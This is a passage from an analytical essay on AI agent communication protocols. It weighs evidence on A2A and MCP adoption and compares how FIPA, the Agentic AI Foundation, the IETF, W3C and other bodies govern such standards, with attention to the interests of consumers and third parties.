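The evidence of use elsewhere is weaker. The foundation mentions production use in supply chains and financial services but gives no figures. Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents*, which marked A2A's first anniversary, presented FoldRun, an agent that predicts the shapes of proteins. The biotechnology company it quoted was still evaluating the agent. In advertising, a trade body's registry of MCP and A2A agents had ten entries when PPC Land reported on it.

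The most useful measure of adoption would be the number of tasks that one organisation's agents hand to another's, but neither the Linux Foundation's announcement nor the Agentic AI Foundation's includes it. The evidence that outsiders can collect is discouraging. In the week of 9 August 2026, the personal site veda.ng checked 28 large consumer and business websites for Agent Cards and found none. LinkedIn and Netflix appeared to return a file, but in each case it was an ordinary web page. This fits with the few hundred cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found in a much larger search.

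A crawl can't detect agents that are on private networks or share their agent cards only with partners, so there may be a good deal of A2A use that outsiders can't count. Still, a household's assistant searching the open web for agents would find almost none.

### Five of 22

Only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A, according to a caption in Rijo's November 2026 article. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, October 2026) reports the same figure in a study of privacy settings, which recorded the protocols each company used as part of a wider audit.

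"AI firms" is a loose description of their sample. Kochar and colleagues took the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI start-ups, and two more companies with popular chatbots, xAI and DeepSeek. The list includes the chip makers TSMC and SK Hynix, and four of the 22 had no assistant or agent product for the public at all. For the rest, the researchers read the documentation to see which protocols each company used in its own products and which ones worked with its models in some other way:

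| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it in its own products | 16 | 5 |
| Uses it, or works with it through a partner or third party | 18 | 12 |

The five A2A users appear to be Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and Databricks. The study's tables also list Samsung as a user of both protocols. Leaving Samsung out of the first row reproduces all four totals, so the true figures may be 17 and 6. The researchers describe the evidence for three of the twelve, Apple, Meta and Databricks, as minimal.

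The sample of 22 also leaves out most of A2A's best-known backers. It includes Google and Microsoft, but not the other six supporters that the Linux Foundation names (AWS, Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow), nor Huawei. A sample of business-software companies would surely have produced a higher share, so "5 of 22" is a poor estimate of A2A's use across the industry.

The audit is better evidence about consumer assistants, the kind our household would have. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek don't use A2A in their own products, although their models can run inside A2A agents on other companies' platforms. In A2A's favor, no other agent-to-agent protocol had more than one user among the 22. KQML's problem of rival dialects has mostly gone, apart from the split between A2A versions 0.3 and 1.0.

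### Developers who didn't need it

Some developers have considered A2A and decided not to use it. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, Mohamed Khalfallah of the consultancy Emerton Data says the firm automates one process at a time for its clients. It uses MCP heavily for this and has had little need for A2A, though Khalfallah expects that to change as clients start to combine agents.

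Credal's *What happened to A2A Protocol?* argues that MCP already covered most of what A2A offered, and that adopting a second protocol meant days of study and a whole communication layer to maintain. With MCP, a developer could connect Claude to services such as GitHub in under ten minutes. Credal sells software for managing MCP connections, so it profits if readers agree, and its title overstates the case against a protocol with 14 million monthly downloads. But the complaint about duplicated work is reasonable, given how similar the two protocols have become.

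The most informative account comes from a company that did adopt A2A. Rachel Neriya Schifter, in Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, describes an assistant at the cloud-data company Eon that answers questions about a business's own records. About twenty specialist agents sit behind it in one service and communicate by ordinary function calls. Eon moved to A2A only when three specialists had to live elsewhere:

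- one held passwords that the assistant had no business holding;
- one had to be updated on a different schedule;
- one was any agent that a customer might want to plug in, built by the customer's staff with tools that Eon didn't run.

Schifter writes that custom HTTP connections would have worked for the first two. The third required a shared protocol because Eon could neither inspect such an agent nor write a connection for it in advance. Schifter would choose A2A again, although Eon needed it for only one case in more than twenty. That is more striking because the account appeared on the blog of the foundation that hosts A2A.

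Rao Surapaneni of Google, who helped launch A2A, makes much the same distinction. In The Information's *Panel Recap*, Surapaneni says that MCP "works great" for a single developer or department with full access to its data and tools, and that A2A is for working across silos.

### How far MCP has spread

MCP is far ahead on every comparable measure. In the 30 days to 9 August 2026, veda.ng counted 328 million downloads of MCP's Python kit and 198 million of its JavaScript kit. The Python kit had about 23 times as many downloads as A2A's. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all added support for MCP, although it came from a competitor. Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores* cites an industry estimate of more than 10,000 public MCP servers, and notes that OpenAI requires developers to set up an MCP server to offer an app inside ChatGPT.

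Download counts also overstate MCP's use. Many AI toolkits include the MCP kit automatically, so a developer can download it without deciding to use it. MCP has no public count of tool calls either.

Surveys of companies are also hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026) reports that the security company Snyk studied 3,044 corporate software environments. Of the organisations that used AI, 46.9% had agents, MCP servers or both. More than half of these had both, so at least 23% of the organisations using AI had MCP servers. The study doesn't show how often anyone used the servers, or whether any of the agents dealt with outsiders.

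The crawl of 28 sites also looked for the file that a draft MCP standard would use for discovery on the open web, and again found none. The absence matters less for MCP, because its users mostly find servers through registries and lists, or already know which one they want.

Large websites will publish a file for AI systems if it is easy enough. Between 12 and 14 of the same 28 sites had llms.txt, a plain text file with instructions for language models on how to read the site. This doesn't show whether the sites would open an agent to the public, because a text file can't take requests such as bookings, whereas publishing an Agent Card invites strangers to send work to a live agent.

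### Which obstacles have gone

MCP's growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that the early standards were held back because the meanings of their messages couldn't be checked. MCP tools are described in ordinary prose, and no formula defines what a server believes when it returns a result, yet developers adopted the protocol. They seem willing to accept meanings they can't check when they control the server or already trust it, as they usually do with a calendar or a company database. They may not be as willing with A2A, which is meant for agents that have no such relationship.

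Language models have removed most of the work of building and agreeing on ontologies. At Eon, a customer's administrator pastes in an agent's address and login details. Eon's assistant reads the skills and examples on the agent's card, and can send that agent the next question without any new code. In 1999 the two sides would first have had to agree on a vocabulary. Differences in meaning still take some work to handle, because teams at Eon's customers define "active customer" differently. Eon leaves the definition to the remote agent and tells it who is asking.

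The evidence on whether a protocol's weight limits its use is mixed. MCP was easier to start with, and Predoaia and colleagues needed 50% more code for the A2A version of their system. But MCP was lighter partly because developers skipped some of the work. In a survey of MCP developers by Zuplo (2026), a company that sells tools for managing such connections, a quarter of the servers had no authentication, and half of the respondents named security as their main challenge. Cloud platforms and toolkits now handle much of the work of using A2A. JADE did the same for FIPA, and companies still didn't adopt it, so making A2A lighter might not by itself attract many users.

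Existing web interfaces have helped MCP spread, but they compete with A2A. In Zuplo's survey, 58% of the developers were using MCP to wrap an interface they already had, and only 23% were creating new ones. Web services, which once drew potential users away from FIPA, now provide MCP with tools. An inventory system with an HTTP interface needs only a thin layer of code to become an MCP tool, but to become a useful A2A agent it also needs software that can make decisions. Google argues that ordinary interfaces are too rigid for agents, which need to converse and change course. That is a fair point about a three-day repair, but many exchanges between companies consist of a price check or an order, and for those A2A has to compete with plain HTTP and, increasingly, with MCP.

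Agents are now strong enough for people to delegate to. If the early standards saw little use because agents were too weak, use of A2A should now take off, but so far it has grown mostly inside companies and on platforms that one company controls. Many companies also have yet to give their agents much to do. Matthias Zieger of the software company Digital.ai told TechTarget in July 2026 that big enterprises were still looking for individual uses for agents. Stronger agents may also reduce the demand for A2A in some settings. An assistant that can handle twenty tools alone has less need to delegate to a specialist, and Eon's specialists mostly don't need a protocol to work together.

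### The shortage of strangers

The remaining explanation, a shortage of firms whose agents need to deal with outsiders, best explains where A2A has and hasn't caught on. MCP could spread without such firms because a single developer can set up both the agent and the tool and benefit right away. A2A's clearest uses are where outside code has to connect, as with Huawei's apps and Eon's customers. It is nearly absent from public websites, where it would have to serve anyone who sent a request.

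Companies have understandable reasons to hold back. According to veda.ng, a public agent gives attackers a new target, and large consumer brands have spent years trying to keep bots out. Many companies would also rather have customers use the assistant on the company's own site than send someone else's.

Having few others to connect to also discourages early adopters. The town with 1,000 households and 30 plumbers has 30,000 possible pairs. If a tenth of each group adopts A2A, 100 assistants can reach three plumbers, which makes 300 pairs, or 1% of the total. If every household's assistant already supports MCP and a tenth of the plumbers set up MCP servers, 1,000 assistants can reach three plumbers, which makes 3,000 pairs. Such universal support is nearly true of the large AI companies that Kochar and colleagues studied. The first plumber to adopt MCP therefore gains ten times as many potential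 customers as the first to adopt A2A, for about the same effort.

Agents that don't know each other also need a way to identify each other. This problem is bigger than it was in FIPA's day because agents can now spend money and change records, and Zieger considers it more urgent than coordination. Eon ran into a mild form of it because A2A had no standard place to state which person was asking. Eon put the user's name inside the context ID, which works only because Eon runs the software at both ends. An outside agent, such as a plumber's, would have no reason to look for a customer's name there or to believe it. Edwards finds that the industry has largely settled on A2A and MCP for communication and tools, but not on any of the many competing approaches to identity and delegation. The identity scheme with the most downloads, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, shows a website which agent is making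 a request but not whom the agent acts for.

A2A could still grow without solving all these problems if platform owners did for it what Huawei has done. A company that controls a phone or a marketplace can check its members' identities and require them all to use one protocol, so an app maker doesn't have to wait for others to adopt it first. At present, pressure from platform owners mostly favours MCP. For example, a plumber who wants bookings from ChatGPT users has to set up an MCP server, and an A2A card wouldn't help.

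## Who writes and controls the standards

A plumber who sets up an MCP server to get bookings from ChatGPT also depends on whoever can change MCP. When A2A went from version 0.3 to 1.0, developers with working agents had to rewrite part of them or rely on a compatibility mode, and most had taken no part in the decision. How much say they could have had depends on who may join the organisation behind the protocol, who votes, who owns the name and the patents, and how a proposal becomes a rule.

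### FIPA's members

FIPA was an association that almost any organisation could join, including companies, universities and government bodies. Leonardo Chiariglione, an engineer at Telecom Italia's research laboratory who had earlier started the MPEG group for video standards, led its founding in 1996. By 2002 it had 56 members. Members didn't have to use the standards.

FIPA published calls for proposals, and its members developed the proposals into specifications. Each specification began as preliminary and could then become experimental and finally standard. In December 2002 FIPA promoted about two dozen to standard, including those for its contract net protocol and message format.

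Patents were a weak point of FIPA's standards. FIPA warned in its specifications that using them might infringe the patents of members or outsiders, and left implementers to get any licences they needed. A small firm that built a FIPA agent could in principle have had to pay licence fees to a company that had helped write the specifications.

In 2005 FIPA's members voted to move into the IEEE Computer Society, which accepted FIPA as one of its standards committees that June. FIPA said that agents had to work with other software, so their standards belonged in a wider engineering body. The IEEE approves a standard only if at least 75% of the balloting group votes and at least 75% of the votes, excluding abstentions, are in favor. By the time FIPA joined, few users were asking for changes, and the committee never produced a successor to the 2002 specifications. FIPA had been open to nearly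 everyone and no single company controlled it, but few companies adopted its work.

### From Google to a foundation

At first Google decided what went into A2A's specification. In June 2025 it gave the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. The Linux Foundation (2025) promised that A2A would "remain vendor neutral". AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as founders, and IBM followed when its own protocol merged into A2A. Each of the eight companies has had one seat on A2A's technical steering committee, which makes the final decision on changes.

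The gift also settled who controls the A2A name and most of the patent question. The Linux Foundation normally holds its projects' trademarks, so Google can't take the name back for a product of its own. A2A's Apache 2.0 licence lets users freely use any patents that contributors hold on their contributions, though it can't bind a company that contributed nothing. Anyone who dislikes a change may copy the specification and develop it separately under another name. This protects users of an ordinary program quite well, but it does less for users of a communication protocol because an agent that follows a private version has no other agents to communicate with.

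In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation inside the Linux Foundation, with MCP as one of its first three projects. MCP reserves no seats for companies, and people take part as individuals. Anyone can write a proposal, but a maintainer must sponsor it and the core maintainers must approve it. Lead maintainers can veto any decision, and the first were MCP's creators at Anthropic. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026.

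### What a seat costs

When it took in A2A, the Agentic AI Foundation argued that direct competitors will only work together "under governance that no single participant controls". Its membership terms show who shares that control. The dues below are for companies that don't yet belong to the Linux Foundation; existing members pay $5,000 to $20,000 less.

| Tier | Dues | Governing Board | Technical Committee |
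|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight at most, all taken) | $370,000 | A guaranteed seat each | A seat each |
| Gold | $220,000 | A shared seat, filled by election | None |
| Silver | $10,000 to $95,000, by number of employees | None listed | None |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None, and no vote | None |

The last column comes from *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), which describes the Technical Committee as having one representative from each Platinum member. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. Nalley chairs the board and works for AWS, one of the eight Platinum members.

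The foundation's claim is accurate but incomplete. Google and Anthropic have one seat each, so neither can force a decision through alone, and anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings. The rivals OpenAI and Anthropic have also turned OpenAI's own software kit and a community project into a shared standard called MCP Apps. It is the first official extension to MCP and lets a tool display forms and charts inside a chat. Nalley credits MCP's move to the foundation for this collaboration, although OpenAI had already adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it.

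The Agentic AI Foundation announced eight Platinum members at its launch: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Together they can outvote everyone else, and Platinum seats are capped at eight. By May 2026 the foundation had 190 members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members as Enterprise and Government Adoption*. The only board member from outside the eight whom Nalley names is a vice president at Shopify, who represents the Gold tier.

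Of the eight companies on A2A's steering committee, only AWS, Google and Microsoft are Platinum members of the foundation. Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow are Gold members. These five still have a say over A2A's message formats, because the foundation leaves technical decisions to each project. But unlike Anthropic, they have no seat on the committee that would review a new project, such as a bidding protocol.

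Within a day of the launch, Melvin Carvalho criticised the fees on a W3C mailing list, writing that they looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that W3C and the Eclipse Foundation charge fees too, mostly to pay their staff. That is a fair defence of charging, but Cornejo overlooks the difference in what the fees buy. A large company pays W3C more than a small one does, but each has one vote, whereas the top fee at the Agentic AI Foundation comes with guaranteed seats.

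If plumber B's firm has fewer than 100 employees, it could join for $10,000. It could then send someone to the working groups, but it wouldn't be guaranteed a vote on the board.

### A show of hands in Vienna

The Internet Engineering Task Force has no members and so charges no membership fees. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and participants speak for themselves rather than for their employers. Working groups decide by rough consensus, meaning a chair judges whether the group has dealt with the objections. Participants must disclose any patents they know of that cover what they propose, but they don't have to license them for free.

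A steering group at the IETF decides which working groups may exist, and one of its members can hold up a charter. In August, Roman Danyliw blocked the draft charter for DAWN, the discovery group. The ballot showed that the charter had enough support to pass once the block was resolved.

The proposal for agentproto, a group on agent communication, changed considerably before it came to a meeting. Under a draft charter that Raggett (2026) circulated in January, the group would probably have used protocols such as A2A as the baseline for its own. By July the organisers wanted to build a new layer below A2A and MCP and above the transport. It would keep track of long interactions that involve several parties and mix speech, text and files. In their example, a traveller says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", and the cancellation has to reach the right agents down the chain without stopping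 the others.

*Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) lists nine proponents, including three from Huawei and one each from Nokia, Alibaba and China Mobile. None has an address at Google or Anthropic.

On 23 July 2026 the chairs put eight questions to the room in Vienna. The IETF (2026) minutes, a draft that one of the chairs compiled with an AI agent, give these results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
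|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
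| Willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These were non-binding shows of hands, and two of the results are hard to reconcile. Only 78 people approved of the scope or had no opinion on it, so dozens must have voted to form a group "with this charter" after rejecting the charter's scope. Presumably they expected to rewrite it. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, offered another reading at the end, saying that people shouldn't confuse "is it correct" with "is it complete". The last row may matter more in the long run, because more than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as to build anything, and FIPA had no shortage of documents.

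At the meeting, Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild on a new IETF layer when their protocols already handle sessions and context at scale. Maxwell Gerber had pointed out in the chat that MCP was about to remove sessions, which it did five days later.

Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the proponents, had already taken MCP's trouble with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was needed. Ted Hardie had suggested describing the work as a way to pass context between parties, so that people at MCP and A2A wouldn't see it as a replacement. After Pallagatti's question, Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has a context ID for grouping related work, and Brian Trammell replied that the IETF could define what such an ID means and let A2A adopt the definition.

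Trammell's suggestion is the most convincing because it would require the least work from A2A's developers. To adopt the full layer, they would have to rebuild working software to gain features that matter mostly to voice and video. Stephen Farrell also doubted that agents could safely pass such complicated authorisation information, and wanted the IETF to wait until somebody had shown that it works. A contributor from MCP had shown some goodwill by proposing a change to the draft charter, but the minutes record no promise by either project to use what the IETF produces.

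It is unclear whether the IETF has chartered the Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) group. The group's page read "Not chartered yet" at the start of July, and the July meeting ended with plans for a new mailing list and more work on the charter. In November, an IETF agenda for the session on auditing listed agentproto as related work without giving its status.

The IETF can also act through existing groups. According to the ballot on IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the May draft of the OAuth group's new charter included extensions for automated agents that act for users. MCP relies on OAuth for logins, so its developers could use such extensions without adopting a new layer.

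### W3C, ISO and ITU

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's standards, lets any five people start a community group, and joining one is free. The Semantic Agent Communication Community Group wants to standardise how agents express identity, delegation and intent. Under its draft charter, anyone may object to a decision within seven days by giving technical reasons. Five participants, each from a different organisation, can force an election for the chair, and changing the charter requires two-thirds of the votes cast. Contributors also sign a licence that covers their patents. Plumber B would have as much formal power in this group as Google, but neither would have to use the group's reports, because they are not W3C standards.

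The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is made up of national standards bodies, one per country, and companies take part through them. An international standard needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, with companies as paying participants. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) lists ISO and the ITU among the many bodies working on AI standards, and finds less duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect. At the Vienna meeting, Arnaud Taddei urged agentproto to build on the ITU's work instead of repeating it. Neither ISO nor the ITU has a widely used protocol for passing tasks between agents.

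### Speed and review

Companies have moved much faster than the agentproto group. Meta and Sierra took the Personal Agent Protocol from announcement to version 1.0 in 38 days. Fullstory's *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap. Agent Experience Is the Work* reports that Shopify has enabled the protocol for every merchant on its platform. The agentproto group held its first side meeting in Montreal in November 2025 and took eight months to reach a show of hands, during which A2A reached version 1.0.

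This speed creates work for everyone who built on the previous version. *A2A vs. MCP* (Tamasevicius, 2026) describes a probe of 487 server addresses from an MCP registry, some weeks after the July revision. Only 22 supported the revision's new method for discovering what a server can do, while 243 responded only to the handshake that the revision had removed. MCP's maintainers have promised to keep some other outdated features valid for at least a year. A slower process might have spared developers some of this work, or it might have left them with unwanted sessions for another three years.

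Entrenchment is harder to measure. A founder can stay influential without a veto because it employs the engineers who know the design best and can put each new feature into its own products first. Anthropic's early design choices for MCP were not permanent, since Google played a leading part in making the protocol stateless. But Google is a Platinum member with engineers to spare, so its example doesn't show that a small firm could change the protocol too.

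An organiser of agentproto argued the opposite in the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), saying that a standards body collects more views and that the result usually has "far greater reach and adoption" than one company's work. FIPA is an obvious counterexample, and so is MCP, which spread while Anthropic still owned it. The standards that MCP and A2A are built on are better evidence for the argument. Sarker (2026), another proponent, notes that both protocols rely on HTTP, OAuth and TLS (the encryption that protects web connections), and the IETF maintains all three.

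But two of those standards began in companies. Netscape released the forerunner of TLS in 1995 to protect purchases made through its browser, and the IETF published its own version in 1999, when the web already depended on the protocol. Developers at several web companies drafted OAuth in 2007, and the IETF completed OAuth 2.0 in 2012. In both cases, people were already using what companies had built when the IETF took over responsibility for changes. That order would suit A2A better than a new layer designed in advance, though the Agentic AI Foundation would have to hand over a project it has only just taken in.

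### Who speaks for the household

All eight companies on A2A's steering committee sell software or computing services to businesses. The household shares their interest in getting messages delivered, but its interests differ from theirs over what happens if the pipe still drips after the repair. A2A lets B's agent mark the repair as completed and gives the household no state in which to dispute it. There is no evidence that the omission was deliberate, but a consumer advocate with a vote might have asked for such a state.

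The Agentic AI Foundation's members include a consumer group, Consumer Reports. TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* lists it among the new Associates, along with the US Army and several universities. Nalley says the working groups are open to members at every level, so Consumer Reports can argue its case there, but it can't vote.

One alternative is to reserve board seats for different groups. AgenticAdvertising.org, which promotes a standard for agents that buy and sell advertising, divides its 40 board seats equally among marketers, publishers, agencies and technology companies, with none for the people who see the advertisements. Its president told Marketing Brew that the aim was to avoid "a standard built by techies". According to Marketing Brew's *Agentic advertising trade group debuts board amid broader industry adoption*, 22 seats were filled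 by September 2026, including all 20 for technology companies and publishers but only two of the 20 for marketers and agencies.

The IETF reserves no seats for end users, but the Internet Architecture Board, which advises it, holds that IETF decisions should favour them when interests conflict. Mark Nottingham set out this principle on the board's behalf in *The Internet is for End Users* (2020). Few end users attend IETF meetings, so the principle depends on engineers raising their interests, as some did in Vienna. Naveed Ihsanullah asked who would remain responsible for an agent's actions after its session had ended and its credentials had expired. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would help to assign legal liability. Altanai Bisht objected to ruling the security of agents' behaviour out of scope, because a protocol could at least help applications to detect fake calls.

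Governments and the older standards bodies have more experience considering consumers' interests. ISO has a committee on consumer policy, and the European Union helps fund ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work. Biometric Update reports that NIST has decided to look at how consumers, as well as businesses, use agents. None of these organizations has a vote on A2A or MCP.

Third parties are even further removed. To mend the pipe, B may have to shut off the water to the flat downstairs on Thursday morning. The neighbour in that flat has no agent in the exchange and isn't named in any message. If the work floods the neighbour's ceiling, the task's history would show who ordered the repair and what B's agent had permission to do. But an A2A agent has to answer a stranger's request to see a task as if the task didn't exist, so the neighbour would need the household, B or a court to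 release the record.
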